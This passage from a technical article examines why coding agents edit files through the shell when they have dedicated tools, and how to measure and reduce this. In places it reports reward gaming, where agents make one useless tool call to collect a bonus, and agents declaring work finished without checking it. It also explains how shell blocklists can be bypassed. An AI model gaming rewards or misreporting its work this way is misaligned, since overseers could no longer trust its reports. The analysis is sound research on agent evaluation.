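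In OpenHands, the file viewer gained almost exactly the share that shell inspection lost. This may not have been a straight replacement, because the agent's rollouts also became much longer. Assuming one action per turn, it went from about nine shell inspections per rollout to eight, and from about seven uses of the viewer to 20. It seems to have added a lot of viewing while using the shell almost as much as before. This fits with the agent rereading files after editing them more often, which rose from 73.6% to 98.1% of rollouts in the same training run.

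Each harness had one training run, so some of these differences could be chance, and Du and colleagues don't claim a general trend. But the results are evidence against the idea that an outcome reward always shifts coding agents toward the shell.

In other coding studies too, agents did not simply switch from their tools to raw commands. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a software-engineering agent made more bash calls after reinforcement learning, but it also used its file editor to replace text more often, because it spent longer testing and revising its work. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) describes an agent that at first found, read and wrote files with separate tools. After training, 71% of its calls went to a tool that builds and checks the project and 14% to one that upgrades dependencies. About 80% of its training tasks concerned dependencies, so it had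 specialised in the tools suited to them.

Training can also narrow an agent's habits within the shell. Sutawika and colleagues gave their code-search agent a terminal and no other search tools, and during training its commands became concentrated on `rg`, a fast text-search program, and `sed`. Such an agent might keep using these commands if a developer later gave it dedicated search and view tools, though the study didn't test that.

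Researchers could measure a drift to the shell mostly with existing methods. The harness in *SWE-MILE* (2026), a system for training coding agents, provides search, read and edit tools alongside bash. It already analyses shell commands to identify those that search or read files, and detects edits by checking whether the code has changed. Running the same analysis on versions of the model saved throughout training would show whether its substitution rate was rising.

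## How can reading traces reveal tool avoidance and its cause?

A trace records every call an agent made, so a reviewer can find tool avoidance by checking whether a provided tool could have done what each shell command did. The trace also shows whether the agent tried the tool first, which narrows the possible causes. To confirm a cause, the reviewer has to change one thing and run the task again.

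### Why scores hide it

Most coding benchmarks score only the final state of the files. If the timeout in `settings.py` is now 60 and nothing else has changed, the score is the same whether the agent used the edit tool or `sed`.

Gupta and colleagues analysed about 154,000 traces from 38 models and found large differences in behaviour between models with equal scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but they tested their work differently. Opus ran the project's tests increasingly often in the second half of its runs, while Gemini relied on throwaway tests it had written and ran the project's tests only at the end.

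A patch that passes the tests isn't always a good fix, either. Ceka and colleagues found that agents' passing patches were typically longer and more complex than the developers', and that some didn't fix the underlying bug. A reviewer should therefore read successful runs as well as failed ones, especially since most tool avoidance by an agent that is good with the shell will occur in successful runs.

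### Step 1: record what the model saw

An agent can only avoid a tool that the harness showed it, so the reviewer needs the tool names and descriptions the model received at each step. The reviewer also needs the history the model received, which can differ from the saved conversation.

The log of a run may not match the input the model received. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues built adds the agent's current plan to the input at every turn without storing it in the history. When the history grows too long, the full version of the harness replaces old tool results with short stubs, then summarises the oldest steps if necessary. An early error from the edit tool may therefore be in the log but missing from the input by the time the agent chooses `sed`. Saving the exact input at each step lets a reader check whether the error was still there.

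Some calls to provided tools should not count towards the adoption rate. In that study, even agents given bash and no file tools could call one tool to update their plan and another to retrieve old results. Counting those calls could give such an agent a high adoption rate.

The reviewer should also check that the model chose to run the command. A shell command that the harness always runs at a certain point is not evidence of the model's preferences. Ceka and colleagues compared the traces with each agent's source code and documentation; some of the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps.

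### Step 2: split commands into operations and match them to tools

Suppose the timeout agent has its usual four tools (search, view, edit and run-tests) but sends this single command to bash:

`grep -n TIMEOUT settings.py && sed -n '1,40p' settings.py && sed -i 's/TIMEOUT = 30/TIMEOUT = 60/' settings.py && pytest && git diff`

| Part of the command | Operation | Provided tool that could have done it |
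|---|---|---|
| `grep -n` | Search | search |
| `sed -n` | View | view |
| `sed -i` | Edit | edit |
| `pytest` | Run tests | run-tests |
| `git diff` | Inspect changes | None |

This one call contains four operations that count towards the substitution rate: all of them except the `git diff`.

The reviewer has to classify each part by what it does, not by the program's name. Gupta and colleagues, for example, labeled `sed -n` as reading and `sed -i` on a source file as editing. Mak and colleagues grouped commands by program, with `sed`, `grep` and `cat` in one family. That was enough to compare general styles of shell use, but it can't show which provided tool a command replaced.

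The reviewer should also count only the operations that ran. When commands are joined with `&&`, each one runs only if the previous one succeeded. If `grep` had found no match, it would have returned an error code, and the agent would not have viewed, edited or tested anything.

Edits are easy to undercount because agents often rewrite a whole file instead of replacing a line. When Xu and colleagues split the commands of their bash-only agents into operations, they found these averages per run:

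| Model | Edit | Write | Search | Read | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 7.6 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 32.3 | 30.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to edit a file only once every two runs. But it wrote files 18 times per run, and Xu and colleagues often saw it rewrite the same file several times in a row. An edit tool could have made some of those changes. Other writes probably created new test scripts, which a tool that only replaces text can't create. To tell these two kinds of write apart, the reviewer has to check whether the file already existed.

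Scripts are harder to split into separate actions. When GPT-5.5 had tools as well as a shell on the APEX-Agents office tasks, 97% of its shell calls contained a block of embedded text, typically a program. Mak and colleagues exclude embedded code when they count commands, so the typical call counted as one command. A program that opens a spreadsheet, searches it and changes a cell would look like a single use of `python`. The reviewer could read each script, have a language model label it, or record which files the script opens and changes as it runs.

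Counting every shell command as raw is the opposite mistake, because some shell commands run the tools an agent was given. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a benchmark of agents' long-term memory, compares OpenAI's Codex with an agent that runs retrieval helpers from the shell. It reports that Codex used 21.8 raw exploration commands per question, while the agent with helpers used 1.2 raw commands and 18.0 that relied on the helpers or on prepared summaries. A count of bash calls alone would not show this difference. Codex presumably had no such helpers, so its raw commands are not evidence of avoidance.

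Some operations will remain unclear, so the reviewer can report the substitution rate as a range. In the earlier invented run, the agent did 8 operations with provided tools and 12 through bash. Suppose it did 5 more inside a script that nobody can interpret. If no tool could have done those 5, the substitution rate is 12/20, or 60%. If the tools could have done all of them, it is 17/25, or 68%.

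### Step 3: check what each call changed

A call can report success without doing what the agent wanted. If the agent runs `sed -i 's/TIMEOUT=30/TIMEOUT=60/'` and the file has spaces around the equals sign, `sed` changes nothing and still reports success. The edit tool would have returned an error. A reviewer who compares only reported errors would conclude that `sed` was more reliable.

In Mak and colleagues' simulated software company, agents with only bash fully completed about half of their tasks, although the great majority of their calls returned success. Agents with a shell failed most often by declaring the work finished without checking it.

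Comparing the files before and after each step is more informative. Gupta and colleagues reconstructed the agents' files throughout each run and measured how close they were to a correct fix. They represent a fix as the set of lines it adds and removes. The distance from a correct fix is

D = 1 − (lines of the fix already in place / all lines of the fix)

calculated for whichever known correct fix is closest. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has made every change in that fix. If it rises again, the agent has undone some of its progress, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did much more than Opus 4.6 in spite of their equal scores.

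The timeout fix replaces the line `TIMEOUT = 30` with `TIMEOUT = 60`. A correct edit takes D from 1 to 0, but so does the `sed` command that also changes the upload timeout to 600, because D ignores extra changes. Gupta and colleagues designed D this way because many runs contain harmless additions, and they rely on the tests to judge the result.

A reviewer studying tool avoidance is looking partly for unwanted extra changes. Gupta and colleagues considered an alternative measure that divides the number of shared lines by the number of lines in either set of changes, then subtracts the result from 1. The faulty `sed` command changes four lines, two of which belong to the fix, so its distance would be 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. This measure would reveal the extra change, but it would also penalise harmless ones.

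The reconstruction also can't exactly replay `sed -i` or Python scripts that change files, though it can read edits made with the provided tools and some shell edits. In successful runs, it assigns the missing changes to the last edit it could read in that file or, if there was none, to the last shell command that mentioned the file. The timing is therefore least reliable for edits that bypass the edit tool. A developer who controls the harness can avoid this problem by saving the changes after every step.

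### Step 4: separate first choices from fallbacks

For each edit the agent made through the shell, the reviewer should look back through the whole run for calls to the edit tool:

| What happened earlier in the run | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent had not called the edit tool | First choice |
| The agent tried the edit tool on this change and the call failed | Fallback |
| The edit tool failed on another change, and the agent has not tried it since | Stayed with the shell |
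| The agent's last call to the edit tool worked | Switched despite success |

Looking only at neighbouring calls would miss many fallbacks. After a failed edit, an agent may view the file again before it tries `sed`, so the failure and the shell edit are two steps apart.

Mak and colleagues measured how often agents retried a failed shell command, counting a retry only if the next shell call began with the same program. On the simulated company tasks, the retry rate was 76.3% with bash alone and 58.7% when the agents also had tools. Agents with tools may have been quicker to abandon a failed command, but some of the difference may come from the counting method. It doesn't count a retry when an agent runs `python`, checks its current folder with `pwd` and then returns to `python`, and Mak and colleagues found such detours in runs with tools.

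The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a failure. A test run that finds a bug returns an error code even though the test tool worked, and so does a `grep` that finds no match. Gupta and colleagues separated these harmless errors from program crashes and calls that the tool couldn't carry out, and found substantially fewer real failures than the harness had counted as errors. Without this distinction, the reviewer might record an agent as giving up on a broken tool when it was only responding to a failed test.

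Earlier shell use can also cause a real tool failure. The edit tool in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' harness won't change a file that the agent hasn't read in the current session, or one that something else has modified since the agent read it. An agent that edits `settings.py` with `sed` and then tries the edit tool could therefore get an error. If it goes back to `sed`, the second `sed` command looks like a fallback from a faulty tool, even though the first one caused the error.

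### Step 5: read the reasoning before the switch

The text the agent wrote just before its first shell edit may give a reason, such as "the edit tool can't match this text". The reviewer should compare this reason with the earlier tool calls. If the edit tool had already failed twice to match text, the explanation is plausible. If the agent says the tool is unreliable but has not called it in this run, the reason must come from elsewhere, such as its training or instructions.

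The surrounding steps can also show that an apparent mistake was deliberate. In one run that Gupta and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a correct fix early on, then removed it with `git checkout` to see how the original code behaved. It found a second bug this way, then restored the first fix and added another.

A model's stated reason for avoiding a tool may not be the real one, even if it is plausible. The model can leave out what influenced its choice or write a justification that played no part in it, so a stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

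### Step 6: compare tasks, models and training checkpoints

One trace can show what an agent did, but patterns across many traces are more useful for finding the cause:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most models avoid the same tool | The tool or its description has a problem |
| One model avoids a tool that others use | That model's training |
| The agent avoids the tool mainly on one kind of task | The tool lacks an option those tasks need |
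| Avoidance rises between saved versions of a model during training | The training is encouraging it |

These comparisons work only if other conditions stay the same. Gupta and colleagues ran all their models in one harness, but they gave some model families different edit tools to suit their habits. Differences in how those families edit files could therefore come from the tools as well as the models.

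Shell use also varies with the stage of the work. Baumann and colleagues found that after a user makes a request, agents often start by reading files and checking the project's history. Edits and builds become more common later, and the last call is frequently a `git` command. An agent that gets further through its tasks may therefore use the shell more without avoiding any tool. Comparing the substitution rate for edits, rather than the share of all calls that go through bash, removes much of this effect.

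A few long runs can also dominate the results. An agent that switches to `sed` once may use it for 20 more edits, and those edits are not independent decisions. It is safer to calculate the rate for each run and average over runs, or to compare only the first edit in each run.

### An invented example: one rate, two causes

In this invented example, two agents each attempt ten tasks like the timeout task, with four edits per task. Each makes all 40 of its edits with `sed`, so both have a substitution rate of 100% for edits. They use the search and view tools equally often, so their adoption rates are also the same.

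The traces are different:

| | Shell-first agent | Fallback agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical start of a run | search, view, `sed -i` | search, view, edit (error), view, `sed -i` |
| Calls to the edit tool | 0 | 10, one per task |
| Failed calls to the edit tool | 0 | 10 |
| Shell edits that were a first choice | 40 | 0 |
| Shell edits straight after a failed attempt at the same change | 0 | 10 |
| Later shell edits, without trying the tool again | 0 | 30 |

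In every failed call, the fallback agent copies the line number that the view tool prints in front of each line into the old text, so the edit tool can't find a match. This could happen in practice. Gupta and colleagues report that Grok had trouble separating line numbers from the text and did better once they turned the numbers off.

The fallback agent needs a view tool without line numbers or an edit tool that ignores them. Telling it to use the edit tool more would only produce more failed calls. Repairing the tool would not help the shell-first agent, because it never calls the tool. That agent needs a clearer tool description, an instruction or further training, depending on why it doesn't try the tool. The substitution rate alone would not show which remedy each agent needs.

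### Re-running the task with one change

A trace shows that the fallback agent switched after an error, but not that it switched because of the error. To test this, a developer can run the same tasks again with the same model, harness and prompt, and change only the suspected cause. In the invented example, three changes should affect the two agents differently:

| Change | Expected result: shell-first agent | Expected result: fallback agent |
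|---|---|---|
| Repair the edit tool | Still uses `sed` | Uses the edit tool |
| Give the tool a clearer name and description | Uses the edit tool, if the old wording was the cause | Still gets the error and returns to `sed` |
| Withhold the shell | Completes the edits with the tool | Keeps getting errors |

If the fallback agent still used `sed` after the repair, the error would not fully explain the avoidance. Withholding the shell can show whether an agent can use the tool at all, but not why it preferred `sed` when it had both. The developer should also change the name separately from the description, since either could matter.

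*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, gives two examples in which Codex ran the same task twice with the same harness, model and random seed, once with only bash and once with tools added. In one example, the bash-only run failed because errors with nested quotation marks kept the agent from reading the structure of a database, and it eventually wrote the wrong kind of empty value. With tools, the agent used two database calls to see the existing format, then inserted the data correctly.

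In the other task, both runs succeeded, but the bash-only agent took ten steps to recover from a single apostrophe in a note. The agent with tools wrote the note in one call. Both results also appeared in a second harness. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how the tools helped, so they don't show how often such problems occur. The cases also test the benefit of having tools, not why an agent with both tools and a shell would choose the shell.

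One pair of runs is rarely enough, because a model can make different choices each time it attempts a task. Suppose an agent uses `sed` for its first edit in 80% of runs, and this falls to 50% after the developer renames the edit tool. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points, so a drop of 30 points could easily be chance. With 40 runs of each version, the standard error is about 10 points, and the drop would be fairly convincing.

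The developer can reduce this variation by restarting saved runs just before the switch, so that the agent has the same history and files in every attempt. This would also improve the earlier test, in which the edit tool fails in a random half of the runs, because only the result of the edit call would differ between the two halves.

### Checking a model's labels against people's

Large collections of traces take too long to read in full, so researchers often have a language model label the steps. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to label every call. It read each call with the surrounding steps, which helps when the same command serves different purposes, and chose from fixed lists of labels. It also rated its own confidence, and the researchers excluded low-confidence calls from counts that needed precision. But a model can be confidently wrong, so these ratings can't replace a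 comparison with human labels.

Ceka and colleagues relied more on people. Claude Sonnet 4 summarised each step, then several people independently reviewed and corrected the summaries, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

Overall agreement with people can look better than it is. Xu and colleagues used an automatic rule to identify files that were relevant to a task, and compared it with human judgements of 619 file operations:

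| | People: helpful | People: not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: relevant | 561 | 33 |
| Rule: not relevant | 14 | 11 |

When the rule marked a file as relevant, people agreed 94.4% of the time, and the rule found 97.6% of the helpful files. But people considered 575 of the 619 operations helpful, so marking every file as relevant would have been right 92.9% of the time. The rule identified only 11 of the 44 unhelpful operations. People could also consult a model's reasoning while judging, which may have influenced them.

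The same problem would affect a search for tool avoidance if avoidance were uncommon. If an edit tool could have replaced 5% of an agent's shell operations, a model that never reports avoidance would still be right 95% of the time. The reviewer should therefore have people label a sample that includes plenty of likely cases, before they see the model's answers. The reviewer should then report separately how many real cases the model found and how many of its reports were wrong.

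### Software for reading traces

Specialised software can make reading traces faster. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, use language models to search large sets of traces for behaviour that a reviewer describes.

It is better to ask the model reading the traces to find every case where the agent changed an existing file through the shell although it had the edit tool, and to quote the agent's last call to that tool before each change. A broader request, such as "find tool misuse", would mix avoidance with malformed calls, invented tools and overuse. Ordinary code can count the simple commands and calculate the rates. The model can then interpret scripts and ambiguous cases, and people can check a sample of its labels.

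## Can instructions, tool design or removing the shell change the choice?

Of these remedies, only removing the shell reliably stops an agent from using it, but the agent then can't do anything its tools don't cover. Instructions and better-designed tools restrict the agent much less. OpenAI and Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, recommend both but give no figures for how much they help. There is better evidence for programmatic tool calling, which uses fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls, but agents using it score lower than agents with a shell.

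### Telling the model to use its tools

An instruction should help most when an agent overlooks a tool that works. It won't help if the tool keeps failing.

In the starter prompt for its Codex models, OpenAI tells the model: "Strictly avoid raw `cmd`/terminal when a dedicated tool exists." The prompt lists tools to use instead, such as `read_file` and `apply_patch`, and allows the shell only when none of them can do the job. In *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models*, Cursor (2025) describes a milder instruction to "prefer to use the tool instead of shell commands".

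Developers can also put the rule in the shell tool's description. Claude Code's Bash description has listed commands to avoid, such as `grep`, `cat` and `sed`, along with the dedicated tool to use instead of each. Vercel's *Completing the Toolbox*, a tutorial on building an agent, gives the shell tool's description a "when not to use" section that directs the model to the read and search tools.

OpenAI says it optimised its starter prompt on internal tests that included correct tool use, but it doesn't publish the results. Its strongest claim is that adding a dedicated `git` tool, with an instruction to use only that tool for `git` commands, "fully mitigated" the model's use of `git` in the terminal. It doesn't give the rate before the change or the number of runs. OpenAI added the tool and the instruction together, so either could have been responsible. The tool also accepts any `git` command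 as text, so using it is almost the same as using the terminal and requires much less change in the model's behaviour than using an edit tool with its own format.

Other evidence suggests that instructions often fail. In 58% of runs, Claude Code never called Paipuru's file-connection tool, despite an instruction in the prompt to use it. More tool calls may not improve the work, either. In a desktop study covered in the next section, documentation increased tool calls but not accuracy.

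Saying exactly when to use a tool may help. Cursor found that giving Codex the definition of `read_lints`, a tool that reports likely code errors, wasn't enough to make the model use it. Cursor says the model "benefits significantly" from an instruction to call the tool after substantial edits, but again gives no figures. It also doesn't say what the model did without that instruction. The model may have run an error checker in the shell, which would be avoidance, or not checked at all.

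An instruction adds few tokens. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 100 extra tokens in the prompt would have increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's input by about 0.3% when it had only bash.

The larger risk is that the model applies the rule too broadly. When Cursor told Codex to save tokens, the model sometimes abandoned ambitious tasks to avoid wasting tokens. A strict rule against the shell could similarly lead an agent to make 40 separate edits when one script would be better. OpenAI's prompt permits scripts for replacing text across a codebase, but this exception conflicts with its rule to use the shell only when no listed tool can do the work, since `apply_patch` could make all 40 edits.

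A developer who copies such a prompt also has to change the tool names, or the model may call tools that the harness doesn't have.

### Making the tool easier to choose

If a model avoids a tool because it is unfamiliar, the developer can make the tool more like something the model already knows. Cursor says Codex models have only a limited set of tools during training, so they learn to search, read and edit through the shell. Willison quotes an OpenAI insider as saying that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness".

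Cursor therefore gave its tools names and definitions closer to their shell equivalents, such as `rg`. OpenAI reports the best results when a tool's name, arguments and output are close to those of the command it replaces. For the timeout agent, this could mean renaming the search tool `grep` and returning results in that command's format.

OpenAI gives nearly the opposite advice for tools that do something new. It recommends a distinctive name, such as `semantic_search` instead of `search`, and results that look different from those of `rg`. If the results look the same, the model may revert to its usual behavior. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes semantic search for keyword search will probably write poor queries.

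Neither company reports a comparison of the old and new designs. Cursor also added its instruction to prefer tools, so even an internal before-and-after figure might not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the new design.

Other design changes help with tools that fail or lack an option. Anthropic's *Tools reference* documents several in Claude Code:

- **Clearer errors.** The Grep tool used to report "No files found" when it couldn't process a search pattern, even if the text was in the files. It now returns the search program's own error message, so the model can correct the pattern.
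- **Fewer unnecessary failures.** The edit tool often requires the model to have read the file first. Viewing a single file with a simple command such as `cat`, `head` or `sed -n` now counts, so an agent that reads through the shell can still edit with the tool. Anthropic later added single-file `grep` searches.
- **A missing option.** The edit tool can replace every occurrence of a text in a file, which Anthropic's standalone text editor can't do.
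- **An automatic check.** If the user has installed a code-intelligence plugin, Claude Code reports type errors after each edit, so the agent doesn't need a separate build step to find them.

These changes address plausible reasons for choosing the shell, but Anthropic doesn't report whether shell use fell after any of them.

A more flexible tool can also reproduce the shell's mistakes. If the timeout agent uses the edit tool to replace every occurrence, it will also change the upload timeout, as `sed` did. The tool could reduce this risk by showing the affected lines before saving the changes.

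Sometimes the best change is to remove the tool. Claude Code no longer gives its newest models the to-do list tools by default. Anthropic says these models can keep track of their work without a written list, and the tool definitions take up space in the prompt. If a model does a job equally well without a tool and the tool provides no safeguard, the model's rare use of it is a reason to remove it.

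Redesigning tools takes more work than adding an instruction, and a design that suits one model may not suit the next. Cursor says it spends weeks adapting its harness to a model's strengths and quirks.

### Programmatic tool calling

Programmatic tool calling lets an agent combine operations without a shell. Suppose the timeout setting appears in 40 files. With ordinary tool calls, the agent might need 40 separate edits. With programmatic calling, it could write this:

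```
for path in search("TIMEOUT = 30"):
    edit(path, old="TIMEOUT = 30", new="TIMEOUT = 60")
print(run_tests())
```

It works like this:

1. The harness presents the provided tools to the model as ordinary functions.
2. The model writes a program that uses them and sends it as a single call.
3. A restricted runtime runs the program. Each call to `edit` goes through the provided tool, so the tool's checks can still apply. The program has no shell or other way to change the files.
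4. The results of the search and the edits stay inside the program. The model receives only what the program returns, which here is the test result.
5. If a tool call fails and the program doesn't handle the error, the program stops and the model has to write another one.

The last step could easily matter, because the edit tool would reject the change as ambiguous in the file that also contains `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 300`. The program might then stop with only some files changed.

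Mak and colleagues compared this method with direct tool calls and with bash alone. The tools were the same under both methods of calling them. The figures below are calculated from their results:

| Benchmark and model | Tokens, compared with direct calls | Score, compared with direct calls | Score, compared with bash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | −57% | +8.0 points | −16.5 points |
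| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | −48% | −0.2 points | −22.0 points |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | −15% | −1.0 points | −8.4 points |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | −22% | −2.0 points | −6.8 points |

Programmatic calling lowered the estimated cost in all four comparisons with direct calls, but bash alone cost even less in three of them. Mak and colleagues suggest that programmatic calling saved tokens because the model didn't have to read intermediate results. Combining many operations probably wasn't the main source of the savings, since a typical program made only two tool calls.

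The programs were less reliable than direct calls. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of programs reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. On APEX-Agents, the figures were 86.2% and 90.9%. Some of this gap is expected, because one failed tool call can stop a whole program. If two calls each had an independent 93.3% chance of success, both would succeed 87% of the time. That accounts for less than a quarter of the drop on TheAgentCompany. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models also had difficulty coordinating tool calls and handling failures inside a program.

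Weaker models may find programmatic tool calling harder. The Python-only interface that Xu and colleagues tested saved steps and tokens, but it made their weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, less consistent. Its estimated chance of solving a task in all nine attempts fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. The interface differed from programmatic tool calling because the Python code could do anything, but both require the model to write working programs.

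None of Mak and colleagues' agents had both programmatic calling and a shell. Their results show the downsides of programmatic calling for an agent without a shell, but not whether an agent with both would use the shell less.

### Turning the tool into a shell command

A developer can also leave the agent in the shell and put the tool there. For the timeout agent, this would mean installing a small program called `edit`, which the agent could run through bash:

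`edit settings.py 'TIMEOUT = 30' 'TIMEOUT = 60'`

The program could reject ambiguous matches and record each change, as the provided tool does. The agent would keep the familiar interface and could still combine operations, for example by running the tests in the same command.

The native macOS and Linux versions of Claude Code replaced the Glob and Grep tools with two search programs that the agent runs through Bash, according to Anthropic's release notes, *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). Anthropic says this makes searches faster by avoiding a separate tool call, but gives no measurements. Users can still ask for the dedicated tools.

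Someone comparing Claude Code logs from before and after April 2026 could mistake this switch for a sharp rise in tool avoidance, but in versions without the Grep tool, the agent is meant to search through the shell.

Agents seem willing to use tools in this form. In LongMemEval-V2, the agent with retrieval helpers in its shell mostly used the helpers and ran few raw commands. When Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save and reuse scripts, the agents ran saved scripts in 66% of attempts at TheAgentCompany tasks and 58% of attempts at APEX-Agents tasks. But these agents had written the scripts themselves, so they might be less willing to use a developer's program.

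The saved scripts succeeded about as often as new commands with Opus 4.8 but less often with GPT-5.5, by 4.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 6.1 on APEX-Agents.

A shell command is also harder to control than a provided tool. In Claude Code, a permission rule for the edit tool can name the folders it covers, while a rule for Bash matches the text of the command. The agent has to get quotation marks and other special characters right, and it can still use `sed` instead of the new command.

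### Showing the model examples

Examples can help when a model rarely tries a tool or doesn't know how to use it. A developer can put a few in the prompt, as OpenAI recommends for custom tools, or fine-tune the model on many successful traces. Prompt examples take up space in the context window in every run. Fine-tuning avoids this, but the developer must collect the traces and be able to train the model.

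For the timeout agent, these would be traces in which the agent edited files with the edit tool. They should also include jobs that suit the shell, such as a replacement across many files. Otherwise, the agent might learn to use the edit tool even when a script would be better.

Reinforcement learning can also start with examples in the prompt. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trained models to answer questions with a search tool. A model that didn't search would answer from memory, not use a shell. Every training prompt at first contained three worked examples of searching, which the researchers later reduced to two and then none.

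This could help with a tool that is rarely sampled in training, because more groups of rollouts would include it and allow a comparison with the shell.

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the model kept the habit after the examples were removed, and the number of valid searches rose during the last stage. The trained Qwen2.5-7B model answered 49.1% of questions correctly on average across five tests, compared with 41.8% for the best competing method.

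The researchers also compared their method with systems that began with fine-tuning. On the search questions, a smaller model trained with temporary examples averaged 40.2%, and a fine-tuned competitor averaged 37.3%. On two sets of competition maths problems, with a Python interpreter as the tool, each approach scored higher on one set. Temporary examples may therefore be able to replace a large collection of traces.

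It is hard to tell how much the examples contributed, because the main comparisons are with other published methods rather than with the same training without the examples. The reward also included a penalty for never searching, worth 0.02 out of a maximum of 1, which may have helped to keep the model searching.

The schedule for removing the examples also mattered, in a surprising way. When the researchers added a stage with one example between the stages with two and none, the results were much worse:

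| Test | Examples: 3, 2, 0 | Examples: 3, 2, 1, 0 | Untrained model without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75.4% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| 2Wiki | 53.6% | 26.8% | 25.0% |

Ye and colleagues argue that reducing the examples too aggressively taught the model to stop searching early, although the schedule that failed was the more gradual one. That schedule left the model worse on TriviaQA than before any training, which looks more like a training failure than a small loss of search skill. They don't report repeated runs, so the result is better evidence that the method can be unstable than that a one-example stage is harmful.

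For coding agents, the habit of using the edit tool could be harder to keep once the examples are gone, because an outcome reward is the same whether the agent uses that tool or an equally reliable `sed` command.

### Removing the shell

Removing the shell stops an agent from using raw shell commands instead of its tools, whatever its reason for avoiding the tools. But it doesn't fix a tool that fails, and the agent can no longer fall back on the shell when one does.

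The developer also has to close every route to a shell. A safeguard that checks only Bash calls would miss Claude Code's PowerShell tool, and its Monitor tool can also run commands in the background. Even an agent with only edit and run-tests tools could write a test that executes arbitrary code. Removing the shell makes such workarounds less convenient but doesn't by itself make the agent secure.

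The loss of performance depends on the task. In Mak and colleagues' experiment, it was much larger on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. Within APEX-Agents, it was largest for tasks that needed many tool calls. The number of calls is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an awkward set of tools can also increase it.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues found that a weak model benefited from provided tools, but that model also had bash, so the finding doesn't support removing the shell.

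Together, these results suggest that some agents can manage without a shell much better than others:

| Kind of agent | Can it manage without a shell? |
|---|---|
| Searches and reads code, then reports back | Usually, if its tools cover both jobs |
| Makes a fixed set of approved changes, such as updating customer records | Yes, and security rules may require it |
| Analyses documents and spreadsheets | Often, with some loss of quality |
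| Fixes bugs or builds software | Rarely, because it needs to run programs that the tool designer can't list in advance |

Programmatic tool calling can recover some of the efficiency that agents lose when they are limited to approved actions. In Claude Code, a developer can also give the main agent Bash but leave it off the tool list of a subagent, a helper agent with its own task. A subagent that only searches code might lose little without Bash.

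### Narrowing the shell

A less drastic option is to limit which commands the agent can run. Vercel's tutorial allows only commands that begin with an approved word, such as `ls`, `cat`, `find` or `git status`. When the harness blocks a command, it returns a message explaining why, so the model can report the problem instead of claiming success.

This list wouldn't do much to reduce avoidance. It allows `cat` and `head`, which duplicate the tutorial's read tool, but blocks `npm test`, which has no dedicated tool. It also checks only how a command begins, so this would still change the timeout:

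`cat settings.py && sed -i 's/TIMEOUT = 30/TIMEOUT = 60/' settings.py`

Vercel acknowledges a similar gap, in which an agent deletes files through `find`, and says it chose the check for clarity, not completeness.

A blocklist meant to reduce tool avoidance would include only the shell commands that duplicate a tool. The error message for a blocked command could name the tool to use, for example: "Use the edit tool to change files." That would remind an agent that had overlooked the tool. But a developer can't list every way to edit a file. If the harness blocks `sed -i`, the agent can use `perl` or write a Python script.

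Restricting what shell commands can change would be more reliable. The operating system could make the source files read-only for anything the agent runs in the shell, and let only the edit tool write to them. The timeout agent could still search, run tests and use `git diff`, but `sed -i` and a Python script would both fail to change the files. Formatters, code generators and `git checkout` would fail too, so the developer would have to provide tools for them or let a person approve exceptions. Some tests also write files and would need a separate writable folder. This is probably worth doing if every edit has to go through a review, but not if the developer only wants a higher adoption rate.

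## Do rewards for tool use work, and how are they gamed?

Rewarding an agent for calling its tools makes it call them more, often within a few dozen training steps, but in two of the three main experiments its work hardly improved. An agent can also earn the simplest rewards by making one useless call before doing the work another way. The best results came from a desktop agent that first learned tool use from examples and then earned extra reward only for using tools where they helped. In all these experiments, the agent's alternative to a tool was clicking on a screen or reasoning unaided, so how well the rewards would work on coding agents with a shell can only be inferred.

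### Three kinds of tool bonus

A tool bonus is extra training reward for calling a provided tool. In the formulas below, *y* is the outcome reward, which is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variable *u* is 1 if the rollout calls the tool at least once and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the size of the bonus.

| Condition for the bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Any call | *y* + *bu* |
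| A call in a successful rollout | *y* + *byu* |
| A call on a question where tool use is below a target | *y* + *b* × max(*H* − *f*, 0) × *u* |

In the last formula, *f* is the share of rollouts on that question that use the tool, and *H* is the target share. The bonus shrinks as *f* approaches *H* and falls to zero once *f* reaches it.

Kim and colleagues tested the second and third bonuses on their image agent. They took the second from DeepEyes and the third from PixelReasoner, two earlier agents that inspect images with tools. PixelReasoner's version also subtracts reward when a rollout makes more than a set number of calls. Under all three formulas, a rollout receives the bonus at most once, so repeating a call adds no reward.

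### How large does the bonus have to be?

Imagine that the timeout agent trains on harder bugs. It fixes 50% of them when it edits with the edit tool and 70% when it edits through the shell, so the outcome reward favours the shell by 0.2 on average. A bonus for any call makes the tool the better choice when

0.5 + *b* > 0.7, so *b* > 0.2

A bonus that also requires success has to be twice as large, because the agent collects it in only half of its tool rollouts:

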